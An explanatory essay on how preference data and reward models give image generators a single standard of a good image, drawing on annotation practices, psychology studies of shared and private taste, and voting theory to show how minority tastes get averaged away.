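# One standard of a good image or many: serving minority tastes in generative systems

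## How does an image model acquire one idea of a good image?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Two people who give it the same prompt often want different pictures. Given "a cottage by a lake at dusk", one person might want a glossy scene in saturated colour, with a lit window and mist on the water, while another might want something flat and muted, close to a woodcut, with half the sheet left blank. Both pictures would fit the prompt, because it leaves colour, light, finish and composition open. The model usually fills in these details in much the same way for both people. The look that a system gives to every user who has asked for nothing more specific is its shared default.

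Shared defaults depend heavily on human judgements, such as ratings, choices between two pictures and rankings by paid annotators. Developers turn these judgements into a numerical standard and train image models towards it. This works well for people whose tastes match most of the judgements, but it may serve people with minority tastes badly. A minority taste is a stable preference that only a small share of users hold, and those users need not belong to a social minority. How badly the standard serves them depends on how developers make it.

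### Where taste enters

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. They are trained on very large collections of captioned images. The training program mixes each image with random noise, and a neural network learns to recover the clean image from the mixture, using the caption as a guide. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the mixture as (1 − *t*) × image + *t* × noise, where *t* runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). To make a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different image.

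A model at this stage imitates its training images, good and bad, and has no measure of which outputs people prefer. But many developers first filter those images with an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is without regard to any prompt. The best-known predictor comes from LAION, a group that publishes open training data, and was trained on 176,000 human ratings, according to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) notes that this predictor helped to clean the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. Images that score below the cutoff are left out of training, so if the predictor scores a whole style low, the generator has fewer examples of that style to imitate.

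Taste influences the model again after this first training. Developers show people images made from the same prompt, record which ones they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model takes an image, usually with its prompt, and outputs a score that predicts how much people will like it. In the last step, called preference tuning, developers train the generator further so that its images score higher.

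### From choices to a score

A choice between two pictures is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one item wins. If picture A has score *a* and picture B has score *b*, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

If A has a score of 2 and B has a score of 1, the exponent is −1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37 and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%.

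Training uses the formula in reverse, to get scores from people's choices. The reward model's scores start out poor, and the training program adjusts them to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 people chose A, a gap of about 1 fits best. The gap is the same whether all 100 people were wavering and each leaned slightly towards A, or 73 always wanted A and 27 always wanted B, because the scores don't record who made each choice.

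Preference tuning then needs a way to use the score to train the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early method in *ImageReward*. Their generator took 40 steps to turn noise into a picture, and they noticed that after about 30 steps the reward model's scores already predicted which pictures would end up scoring high. So they ran the generator to a randomly chosen late step, scored its predicted final picture, and adjusted the generator to raise that score. They mixed in some ordinary training to keep the generator from changing too much.

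Two later families of methods now dominate, and *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, treats them as related. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected pictures, without a separate reward model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the generator make a batch of pictures for one prompt, scores each one, then subtracts the batch's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes pictures that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

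That division removes the size of the differences between scores, so four pictures scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 give exactly the same training signal as four scored 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this as a hazard, since marginal differences can become extreme signals. Once a generator rarely makes gross mistakes, the small differences left within a batch may come largely from a slight preference for one look, and training still pushes the generator towards that look at full strength. *HPSv3++* (2026), which presents a reward model, reports that pictures also tend to grow more alike as tuning goes on.

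### The first large collections of choices

Whose choices go into the score, and under what instructions, has varied a good deal. Three collections from 2023 set the pattern.

For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web app in which people wrote their own prompts. The app showed two pictures, the user picked one or declared a tie, and a new picture replaced the loser. The training set held 583,747 of these judgements from 4,375 users. The team banned people who clicked implausibly fast, but did not require users to agree with one another, and counted ties as half a win for each picture. PickScore, the reward model trained on these choices, predicted users' picks with 70.5% accuracy. Human judges, who were friends and colleagues of the researchers, scored 68.0%. Guessing would score 56.8% under the same marking scheme, which gives half credit around ties. Kirstain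 and colleagues attribute the judges' low score to not knowing what the user had hoped for when writing the prompt.

ImageReward relied on hired annotators instead of users. They rated each picture, then ranked between four and nine pictures per prompt, producing 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. Applicants took a test, and the team rejected those whose answers agreed too little with those of the researchers and the other annotators. Xu and colleagues grant that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets" but hold that people can reach a consensus when rating and ranking pictures, especially with objective criteria. They list "deviating from the average or mainstream human preference for aesthetic styles" alongside distorted limbs as a fault of existing generators, and so treat the average preference as a target.

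Wu and colleagues built the third collection to train Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2). They hired 50 people to label images and 7 to check the labels, and gathered 798,090 pairwise choices. In the training portion, only one annotator ranked each group of four pictures, so the data don't show whether a second person would have ranked the group differently. The team also did not record which annotator made which choice. According to the dataset's documentation, it is hard in most cases to tell noise from a real difference in aesthetic standards. Without second rankings or annotator identities, later researchers cannot separate the two.

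Wu and colleagues also used ChatGPT to remove style words from the prompts. They had good reason to, because users at the time padded their prompts with fashionable style words, some of them contradictory, and about 15% of the prompts in their source named the same fantasy illustrator. One user had asked for the goddess Isis as a Renaissance oil painting, with two named artists as models. ChatGPT reduced this to a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis. The change made the annotators' job clearer, but it also removed what the user had said about the kind of picture they liked, which left the annotators to judge the result by their own taste.

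### How HPSv3 removes disagreement

The successor model, HPSv3, shows most clearly what happens to disagreement when preferences are turned into a score. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected about 1.08 million images from 16 generators, from photographers and from users of the commercial generator Midjourney. They chose the photographs with their own aesthetic predictor, keeping the top-scoring tenth in each category.

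Applicants then had to pass a test to become annotators. Twenty professional artists had judged 600 pairs of pictures and reached what Ma and colleagues call an 80% convergence rate. They do not define the rate exactly, but if it means the average share of artists who sided with the majority, then an average of four artists per pair preferred the other picture. Each applicant saw 20 of these pairs, drawn at random, and had to get at least 16 right.

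"Right" here presumably means the choice that most of the artists made. If so, an applicant who matched the answer key on 80% of pairs, as the average artist did, would pass about 63% of the time. An applicant with different but perfectly consistent taste, who matched it on 60% of pairs, would pass about 5% of the time. Such a test is meant to catch careless applicants, who would also fail, but it can't distinguish them from applicants whose taste differs.

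Those who passed then judged the main collection, with 9 to 19 people judging each pair. They were asked to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together and choose the picture they preferred. Ma and colleagues recognised that preference is subjective and imposed no fixed standard at this stage. Afterwards, they kept only pairs with an inter-annotator confidence above 95% for training.

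The paper gives no formula for that confidence, and it states the agreement threshold as 90% in some places and 95% in others. The confidence cannot be just the share of annotators who agreed. In one worked example, 8 of 9 annotators agreed (88.9%) and the pair received a confidence of 0.98. In another, 18 of 19 agreed (94.7%), but the confidence was lower, at 0.95. The examples also list ability scores for a few annotators, so the calculation may give some people more weight than others, but this is a guess.

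Whatever the formula, its effect on a contested pair can be roughly estimated. Suppose the rule keeps a pair only if at most one panelist dissents, and suppose that 30% of people firmly prefer the less popular picture. A panel of nine will meet that threshold about 20% of the time, and a panel of nineteen about 1% of the time. Otherwise the pair is dropped from the data. The training labels record only a winner and a loser, so a pair that is kept counts as a clean win, almost always for the popular picture. Whether the pair is kept or dropped, the score does not reflect the preference of the 30%.

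The filter also changes which comparisons remain. Annotators for HPSv2 agreed with one another 93.1% of the time when one picture came from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the other from GLIDE, a much weaker generator. Between two versions of Stable Diffusion, agreement fell to 65.2%. A high agreement threshold therefore tends to keep pairs in which one picture is clearly worse made, and discards many pairs in which two competent pictures differ in style.

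There is a reasonable case for excluding split votes from the training data. Some come from tired annotators or near-identical pictures, and training on them teaches a model little. The resulting model also predicts users' choices well. Trained on the full mixture, HPSv3 matched 72.8% of the choices in a Pick-a-Pic test, compared with 70.6% for the same design trained on Pick-a-Pic alone. The mixture also differed in size and variety, so the gain cannot be attributed to filtering alone, but a score built largely on consensus evidently captures some preferences that individual users share.

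The 95% rule applied to only 652,000 of the roughly 1.52 million training pairs. Ma and colleagues took another 250,000 from the HPSv2 data, using a filtering model they had trained on a hand-selected "golden" set. Pick-a-Pic supplied 350,000 pairs and ImageReward 120,000. The last 150,000 were choices that Midjourney users had made for themselves on Discord, a chat platform, with no panel to review them. Unusual tastes can survive in the Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney data, but only as scattered single votes, and nothing in training links votes by the same person.

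HPSv3 also handles disagreement by predicting a margin of uncertainty with each score, so that a doubtful pair has less influence on the model. Ma and colleagues introduce the margin to address uncertainty or errors that annotators cause, and it raised accuracy on their own test set from 76.3% to 76.9%. A wide margin can indicate that opinions on a picture vary, but it doesn't show who would like the picture.

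The next generation of scoring models uses an earlier score to help decide which human judgements to keep. *HPSv3++* collected new human choices between pairs of images, then checked each one against two automatic judges, a general-purpose AI model and the existing HPSv3. It discarded the choices that both judges contradicted, which cut the aesthetic comparisons by more than a quarter, from 164,000 to 117,000. Many of the discarded labels were surely mistakes. But a person with unusual taste will often contradict a judge trained on the consensus, and the procedure treats that person's choices as errors whenever both judges disagree with them. The test pairs come from the same pruned set, so the new model's reported 79.1% accuracy on aesthetics leaves out the people whose choices would have been hardest to predict.

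### Soundness, fidelity and taste

Relying on majority judgment looks natural partly because "good image" covers several things, and the majority is a fine guide to some of them. An image can be technically sound, with five fingers on each hand, two wheels on a bicycle and the focus somewhere sensible. Everyone dislikes an extra finger, so there is no minority taste to protect there. An image can also be faithful to the prompt, which is mostly a question of fact. Finally, it can suit a person's taste, and someone who prefers grain to gloss does have a minority taste to protect.

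A single score combines qualities such as visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt, and somebody has to set how much each one counts. The HPSv2 guidance explicitly instructed annotators to rank pictures by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to place an attractive, well-formed picture above a distorted one even when the distorted one followed the prompt better. In one example, the prompt asked for a cat with two horns, and a cat with elf ears instead of horns won because the other cat was badly malformed. PickScore developed a similar preference from users' choices alone. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that, compared with a model that only matches pictures to text, it often favored the prettier image, sometimes at the expense of the prompt.

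Newer work partly separates these criteria. *HPSv3++* has people judge fidelity to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately, but its aesthetic judgement still covers plausible anatomy, realistic texture and the absence of obvious AI artefacts, along with composition and colour. High agreement on such a scale does not show that people agree about taste, because they may be agreeing about whether the image is technically sound.

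### Generators tuned this way now

Preference tuning remains standard in the image generators whose makers have described their methods in detail. The fullest account is of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0, which Xu and colleagues tuned on separate scores for fidelity to the prompt, aesthetics and portraits. They tried Bradley–Terry training on pairs of images but preferred the results of a simpler scheme, in which annotators rate each image from 1 to 5 and the reward model learns to predict the rating. Under either scheme, each picture gets one aesthetic score for all users. The portrait score is more contestable, because its annotators rated facial attractiveness and the tuned generator makes faces that score well on it.

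Other makers disclose less but describe the same kind of stage. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists alignment to human feedback among its training steps. *Wan-Image* (2026) reports that its developers use preference data and reward models, and train annotators as aesthetic experts. *Lens* (2026) instead describes tuning a model on written criteria, and cautions that a badly designed reward can reduce diversity.

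The largest recent experiment came from outside the companies that built the models. Arena runs a public site where people vote between two pictures without knowing which generator made them. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million of these votes and used it to tune two current generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. When the preference score was the only reward, an AI judge preferred the tuned FLUX.2-dev to the original in only about half of comparisons, and the tuned Ideogram 4 in about a quarter. The pictures drifted towards what the researchers call "generic embellishment" and sometimes left out things the prompt had asked for.

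Results improved once the team added checks on whether a picture contained what the prompt requested and, for strict prompts, nothing more. In blind votes by users, the best tuned version of FLUX.2-dev scored 69 points higher than the original on Arena's rating scale. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would still prefer the original in about 40% of direct comparisons.

Even training on the combined reward could pull a model away from a style the user had asked for. One prompt requested a picture in the storybook style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish illustrator of children's books. The original FLUX.2-dev kept to the style, but the tuned version drifted into photorealism. Ban and colleagues reviewed 205 of the tuned model's failures and named this drift from a requested style towards cinematic photography as one of two recurring faults. They then built a detector that compares each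 new picture with the original model's version and cancels the reward if the new one has moved towards a photograph against the user's wishes. The detector works only on prompts that call for some other style, so it doesn't help a user who would have liked a storybook picture but didn't think to say so.

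## How much do people disagree about images?

When two annotators choose different pictures, they may have different tastes, or one of them may have been tired or unable to decide. Developers can safely average away the disagreement if it is mostly error, but if it mostly reflects stable tastes, a single score will be wrong for many people, however many votes go into it. Psychologists who separate the two find that stable personal differences are about as large as shared taste in judgements of faces, and much larger in judgements of abstract art.

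### Separating taste from noise

Suppose people rate pictures from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 4. Any single rating can be written as

rating = average + image effect + person effect + image-by-person effect + error.

The image effect is how much better or worse raters in general like a picture than other pictures. The person effect is how generous a rater is. The image-by-person effect is how much more or less a particular rater likes a particular picture than those two effects predict. The error is whatever would change if the same person rated the picture again.

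Raters in general mark the woodcut version of the cottage by the lake one point below the average of 4. Maria is half a point more generous than most, likes woodcuts (another two points) and is in a good mood today (half a point), so she gives it 4 − 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 6. Nobody could tell from that 6 alone how much came from her liking for woodcuts and how much from her good mood. Only repeated ratings by the same person can separate the two, because her mood will vary from day to day while her liking for woodcuts stays the same.

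Researchers have many people rate many pictures twice, then estimate how much each term varies, without needing to work out its value for each rater. Variation in the image effect measures shared taste, the part of their liking that people have in common. Variation in the image-by-person effect measures private taste, the stable part specific to each person. Researchers often set the person effect aside, because a harsh rater and a generous one can still rank the pictures identically.

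Suppose we subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, and 30% of the remaining variance is shared taste, 50% is private taste and 20% is noise. The highest possible correlation between a score and one person's ratings is the square root of the share of variance the score can account for. A perfect average score captures only the shared 30%, so its correlation with a typical person's ratings is √0.30, or about 0.55. A perfect personal score also captures the private 50%, which raises the correlation to √0.80, or about 0.89. More votes would not raise the 0.55, because we calculated it for an average that is already known exactly.

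The same limits apply when people choose between pictures. If ratings follow a bell curve and people pick whichever picture they would rate higher at that moment, the perfect average score predicts about 68% of one person's choices between random pairs, and the perfect personal score predicts about 85%. PickScore's accuracy of about 70% could therefore be close to the limit for any single score, depending on how similar the tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users are.

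### Why averages look more solid than they are

For a long time, psychologists who studied facial attractiveness reported that people largely agree. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, argued that they had misread their usual measure, Cronbach's alpha. Alpha estimates how closely the average ratings from one group of judges would match those from another group of the same size. It rises with the number of judges, so 80 judges whose ratings correlate at only 0.10 still produce an alpha of 0.90.

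Photographs of ordinary scenes and objects give a similar result. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, researchers repeatedly split their participants into random halves, and the two halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.98. The ratings of two individual participants correlated at only about 0.40.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't prove that tastes differ, either. Hönekopp imagined judges whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with one another's and also at 0.40 with their own earlier ratings. These judges would share all of their stable taste, and the remaining variation in their ratings would be noise.

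### Faces and abstract paintings

Hönekopp therefore had people rate the same faces twice, a week apart. In the first experiment, 31 judges rated 77 black-and-white portraits. Two judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40, but a judge's own two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74. Private taste made up 49% of the stable variance in this experiment, 44% in one with 100 students, and 56% in one where both the faces and the judges included Asian, Black and white people. These figures leave out differences in how generous judges were overall. Those differences may be partly real, since judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer. Counting them as private taste raises its share to between 57% and 65%.

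*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016) used the same method to compare faces with abstract paintings. The 95 participants, all women, saw 100 male faces and 100 paintings, chosen so that both sets ranged from unpopular to popular. Among the women asked to follow their own taste, private taste accounted for 36% of the stable variance for faces and 74% for paintings.

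The table applies the calculation from the worked example to these experiments. Its percentages are shares of the variance left after removing each person's average and some small effects of the testing session.

| Images rated | Shared | Private | Noise | Limit for an average score | Limit for a personal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, 31 judges (Hönekopp) | 40% | 39% | 21% | 0.63 | 0.89 |
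| Faces, 31 judges, mixed ethnicity (Hönekopp) | 32% | 41% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Faces, 100 judges (Hönekopp) | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Faces, own taste (Leder and colleagues) | 50% | 29% | 21% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Abstract paintings, own taste (Leder and colleagues) | 19% | 55% | 27% | 0.43 | 0.86 |

The limit for a personal score is nearly the same for faces and paintings, because each person is nearly as consistent about paintings as about faces. The limit for an average score falls from 0.71 for faces to 0.43 for paintings.

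Leder and colleagues told the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate each image as people in general would. Some annotation guidelines ask for something similar when they mention universal appeal. The instruction made the women agree only a little more. The private share fell from 36% to 27% for faces and from 74% to 68% for paintings. The two groups' average ratings of each face correlated at 0.98, so people seem to know which faces are popular. For paintings the correlation was 0.64. Annotators who try to judge abstract pictures on everyone's behalf apparently have little common standard to use, and their ratings still reflect a good deal of personal taste.

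### Why people agree more about landscapes than about art

Much of the agreement seems to come from what a picture shows. Vessel and Rubin (2010), in *Beauty and the beholder*, had people choose between pairs of images, either photographs of real scenes or abstract images made for the study. Participants were consistent with themselves on both kinds. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports that average agreement between participants, based on correlating each pair of people, was 46% for real scenes and 20% for abstract images. Vessel and Rubin argue that people attach similar meanings to real scenes and so come to like the same ones. When they played down those meanings in further experiments, preferences for real scenes became highly individual too.

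Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, extended the comparison to five kinds of image. Their measure takes each person's ratings, correlates them with the average of everyone else's, and then averages the results. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the values from the original data:

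- faces, 0.85
- landscapes, 0.60
- interiors of buildings, 0.40
- exteriors of buildings, 0.38
- artworks, 0.31

This measure is close to the table's limit for an average score, so it isn't comparable with correlations between two individuals, which are lower. Its square is roughly the share of the variance in one person's ratings that other people's average rating explains, about 72% for faces and 10% for artworks.

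In a second experiment, the same participants judged both landscapes and the exteriors of buildings. They agreed more about the landscapes, although they were equally consistent with themselves about both, so noise can't explain the gap. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) describes a task in which participants showed their liking by tapping keys rapidly to keep a picture on screen longer. They again agreed most about faces, then landscapes, and very little about buildings or art.

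Vessel and colleagues suggest that faces and landscapes matter to nearly everyone in similar ways. People choose companions and places to go, and they tend to like open views and water. Few people have to act on a judgement about a painting, so individual history can influence it more. But shared exposure could produce the same pattern. Chamberlain notes that people grow to like what they have often seen, so agreement about a category need not come from anything in the images themselves.

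The ranking is less firm than these results suggest. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ratings by more than 1,500 twins. In a calculation using one twin from each pair, differences between individuals, including how generously they rated, made up 69% of the variance for abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. Abstract images again produced the most disagreement, but people agreed more about scenes than about faces.

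*XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) found that people agreed no more about landscapes than about art. Its 129 participants, mostly Japanese and Chinese, rated artworks from the Renaissance to Minimalism, fashion photographs and, for landscapes, clips from walking videos filmed in 101 countries. Agreement between people was 0.24 for art, 0.23 for landscapes and 0.19 for fashion. The walking clips may have varied less in appeal than the landscapes in earlier studies, which alone would lower agreement. When participants rated the same item twice, their ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59. Private taste therefore probably makes up between half and two-thirds of stable taste in all three categories. This range is an estimate because the published agreement figures also count it as disagreement when one person gives higher ratings overall than another.

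### Pictures made from the same prompt

These experiments used photographs, paintings and portraits, but the proposed reasons for agreement suggest what to expect from generated pictures. A prompt fixes much of what a picture shows, so two pictures generated from "a cottage by a lake" share most of the meanings that lead people to like the same scenes. They differ mainly in colour, finish and composition. Vessel and Rubin's account implies that people should agree less about which of these two pictures is better than about whether a garden is better than a car park.

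The share of taste that is private also depends on how much the images vary in quality. Hönekopp split each set of faces into two groups, one with the middling faces and the other with the most and least popular. Private taste made up 84% of the stable variance in the middling group and 35% in the group of extremes. The amount of private taste was almost the same in both, but shared taste was nearly ten times larger among the extremes. Sorting the faces by average rating was bound to produce this difference in shared taste, but the same effect applies to image generators. As they make fewer of the gross errors that everyone dislikes, the shared part shrinks, and private taste accounts for more of the choices that remain.

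Choices between generated pictures fit this account but don't prove it. In the worked example, two people would pick the same picture from a random pair about 60% of the time. The HPSv2 annotators agreed at close to that rate when both pictures came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and nearly always when one generator was much weaker. Some of the disagreement over the closer pairs must be noise, because near-equal pictures are hard to choose between.

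### Datasets that keep individual ratings

Laboratory studies use a few hundred images at most. Two larger collections record who gave each rating. Most preference datasets for image generators omit this information or leave it unused. One of the two collections, PARA, contains 31,220 photographs rated by 438 people. Each photograph has about 25 ratings, according to *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025), and each person rated more than 1,800 photographs on average. PARA also records the raters' age, gender, education, personality and experience with art and photography.

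LAPIS does the same for art. Li, Po and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AesBiasBench* as 11,723 artworks rated from 0 to 100 by 552 participants, with about 24 ratings per work. Other papers give slightly different numbers of participants. LAPIS also records participants' age, gender, education, nationality and interest in art.

Ratings linked to the same person can also reveal private taste, even when nobody rates the same image twice. A person who likes muted colours will tend to like them in new pictures, whereas a passing mood won't carry over. So if a model trained on someone's past ratings predicts their later ones better than the average rating does, it must have picked up some private taste. The improvement is a minimum estimate of that taste, since a better model might detect more.

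AVA, an older and larger collection, contains about 250,000 photographs from DPChallenge, a site for themed photography contests, with an average of about 200 ratings each. It gives the spread of ratings for every photograph but doesn't show which ratings came from the same person. Most photographs average between 4.5 and 6.5 out of 10. Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Aesthetics Without Semantics* that this is partly because high and low ratings of the same photograph cancel out. A photograph that half the voters like enough to rate 8 and the other half rate 2 has the same average as one that everyone rates 5.

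AVA's creators noticed that photographs with a wide spread of ratings tended to be unconventional in style or subject, while those with a narrow spread were more conventional. One would expect this if unusual work attracts a minority who love it. But the spread also includes noise and differences in how voters used the scale. Voters may also have been judging how well a photograph fitted the contest's theme, as Parraga and colleagues point out.

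In these studies, private taste means any stable departure from the average, including preferences that a tenth or a third of people share. Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring (2014), in *Beauty in abstract paintings*, sorted their participants into seven clusters that preferred different image properties. *Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder* used a regular checkerboard scrambled in steps of 10%. Most participants favoured either the ordered patterns or the random ones, so averaging the two groups would misrepresent both.

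### Culture, age and training

Culture explains some of these differences. *Aesthetic Preferences for Eastern and Western Traditional Visual Art* reports that Chinese and Western viewers respond differently to the ways traditional Chinese and Western paintings handle perspective, although both groups prefer landscapes to pictures of people. Chamberlain describes studies in which the direction people read affects where they like an object to be placed in the frame. A theory that predicts Americans' colour preferences from the objects they associate with each colour did not predict the preferences of the Himba of Namibia. But studies in several cultures have found a preference for curves over sharp angles.

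Age and training also affect taste. One study that Chamberlain reviews found that four-year-olds notice symmetrical patterns but, unlike adults, don't prefer them. Parraga and colleagues cite findings that experts link quality more closely to originality than non-experts do, and think more highly of challenging or provocative work. Trained people still disagree with each other, though. The professional artists behind HPSv3's test for annotators disagreed about some pairs of images.

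Most of the variation seems to lie inside such groups. In Hönekopp's mixed experiment, Asian, Black and white judges rated faces of their own ethnicity 3.5 on average and other faces 3.3. Private taste typically moved a judge's rating of a face by much more, about 0.8 points. Leder and colleagues still found the 74% private share for abstract paintings in a group of women aged 19 to 33 who were mostly psychology students at one university and included no art experts.

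Even identical twins differ in which images they like. Bignardi and colleagues compared ratings within pairs of people and averaged the results across abstract images, scenes and faces. The correlation was 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated people of the same sex and similar age. Having the same genes and, usually, the same childhood home adds only 0.10, so a developer is unlikely to learn much about which pictures a user will like from the user's age, sex and country.

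## What does a single score learn when people disagree?

Annotators with different stable tastes vote on the same pictures, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns all their votes into one score per picture. That score ranks pictures by how often they win comparisons. A ranking by how much people like the pictures may differ when a majority slightly prefers one look and a minority strongly prefers another, depending on how reliably people choose and which pictures the developers ask them to compare.

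### The voting rule inside the training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified the rule that the score follows. They were studying reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference tuning that developers use for language models. The rule is the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others. For *n* options,

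BC(A) = (1/*n*) × the sum, over every option X, of P(A chosen over X),

where P is the share of all choices that go to A, whoever makes them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited anonymous comparisons of randomly drawn pairs, A's fitted score is higher than B's exactly when A's Borda count is higher than B's.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a picture that wins more often ends up with a higher score. Training adjusts each picture's score until the win rate the formula predicts for it, averaged over the pool of other pictures, equals its real win rate. Every picture faces the same pool, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so a higher real win rate requires a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo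 on scoring tournaments.

The proof works for any kind of option. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same Bradley–Terry reward for image generators, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) also follows the Borda ranking. But the proof assumes that each option's score can be adjusted independently. A real reward model computes all its scores with one network, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, the fitted score can rank A below B when every annotator prefers A. Trained image scorers therefore follow the Borda count only approximately.

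Siththaranjan and colleagues also state the rule more intuitively. If people choose without error, a picture's Borda count is its average percentile across their private rankings. When one person's liking for pictures follows a bell curve, a picture that moves from the middle of the curve to one standard deviation above it gains 34 percentile points with that person. Moving from two standard deviations above to three adds only 2 points, so someone loving a picture raises its score barely more than their liking it a lot.

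Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the rule on an artificial population choosing among options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued the remaining options at twice their number, and the other half valued them at 0. The option at 0.9, for example, was worth 1.8 to half the people and 0 to the rest. Its average value of 0.9 is higher than that of any option people agreed on, but its Borda count is the same as that of the option everyone valued at 0.4. The scores they fitted to simulated choices closely followed the Borda count and differed from the averages.

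The fitted ranking matches average satisfaction if, roughly, people's departures from the average are independent from one option to the next and equally spread for every option. Individual taste in images doesn't seem to meet either condition. Someone who likes one woodcut more than most people do will probably like the next one too, and unconventional photographs in the AVA collection drew a wider spread of ratings than conventional ones.

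The ranking also depends on which pictures are in the comparison pool. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three options. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second option has the highest average. If the third option makes up 2% of the pool, the fitted score ranks the second option first. At 4%, it ranks the first option first, although nobody's taste has changed. The example assumes unlimited data, so collecting more wouldn't help. Adding many near-identical glossy pictures to an image scorer's pool could therefore change how two quite different pictures rank.

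### A polished picture and a grainy one

Suppose a generator can make a polished or a grainy picture from the same prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, 60% of users value the polished picture at 0.6 and the grainy one at 0.5, while the other 40% value them at 0.1 and 0.9. The average value is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40 for the polished picture and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66 for the grainy one. If everyone chooses without error, the polished picture still wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher score, because each person's choice counts equally whether the gap between their two values is 0.1 or 0.8.

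Real people don't always choose the picture they prefer, and they are less consistent when their preference is weak. We can model this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, with the gap between that person's two values multiplied by a temperature parameter, β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the picture they value more. At β = 5, members of the majority pick the polished picture only 62% of the time, while members of the minority pick the grainy one 98% of the time. Overall, the polished picture wins 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 38% of comparisons, so the grainy picture gets the higher score. At β = 20, members of the majority pick the polished picture 88% of the time, and it wins 53% of comparisons overall. The ranking flips at a β of about 16.

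So noise carries information about strength of preference. People who hardly care split their votes and partly cancel themselves out, which gives more influence to those who care a lot. When choices are very noisy, the win rate is close to 1/2 + β/4 × the difference in average satisfaction, so counting votes measures average satisfaction almost directly. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares this with an older model in which people vote for an option with a probability equal to its value to them, so that the vote totals estimate total value without bias. The Bradley–Terry curve is only partly like this because it flattens at both ends, so someone who already picks the grainy picture 98% of the time can hardly show a stronger preference.

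The laboratory data on faces and abstract paintings allow a rough estimate of β for images. The noise in those ratings implies that a perfect personal score would predict about 83% to 85% of one person's choices between random pictures. If each person's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that corresponds to a β of 7 or 8. The polished picture would then win about 41% of comparisons, and the anonymous votes would put the pictures in the right order. A weaker or smaller minority could still lose to the majority even when the averages favour the minority.

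Developers can also discard information about how much people disagree. Halpern and colleagues note that many take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the score, so a 53% win and a 95% win get the same label. HPSv3's filter would probably drop the 53% pair.

Ratings avoid part of the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to numerical ratings by least squares learns the average. Such a model would score the grainy picture higher here at any β. The aesthetic score for Qwen-Image-2.0 comes from 1-to-5 ratings, so the Borda theorem doesn't apply to it. But ratings depend on how people use the scale. A person who often gives 1s and 5s influences the average more than someone with equally strong tastes who stays between 2 and 4.

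### Anonymous votes can't reveal the average

At β = 20, the polished picture in the example wins 53% of comparisons. It would also win 53% in a second population where everyone has the same taste and values the polished picture 0.006 above the grainy one. Yet the grainy picture's average value is much higher than the polished one's in the first population and 0.006 lower in the second. A developer who receives one anonymous vote per person sees identical data from both populations, however many votes come in.

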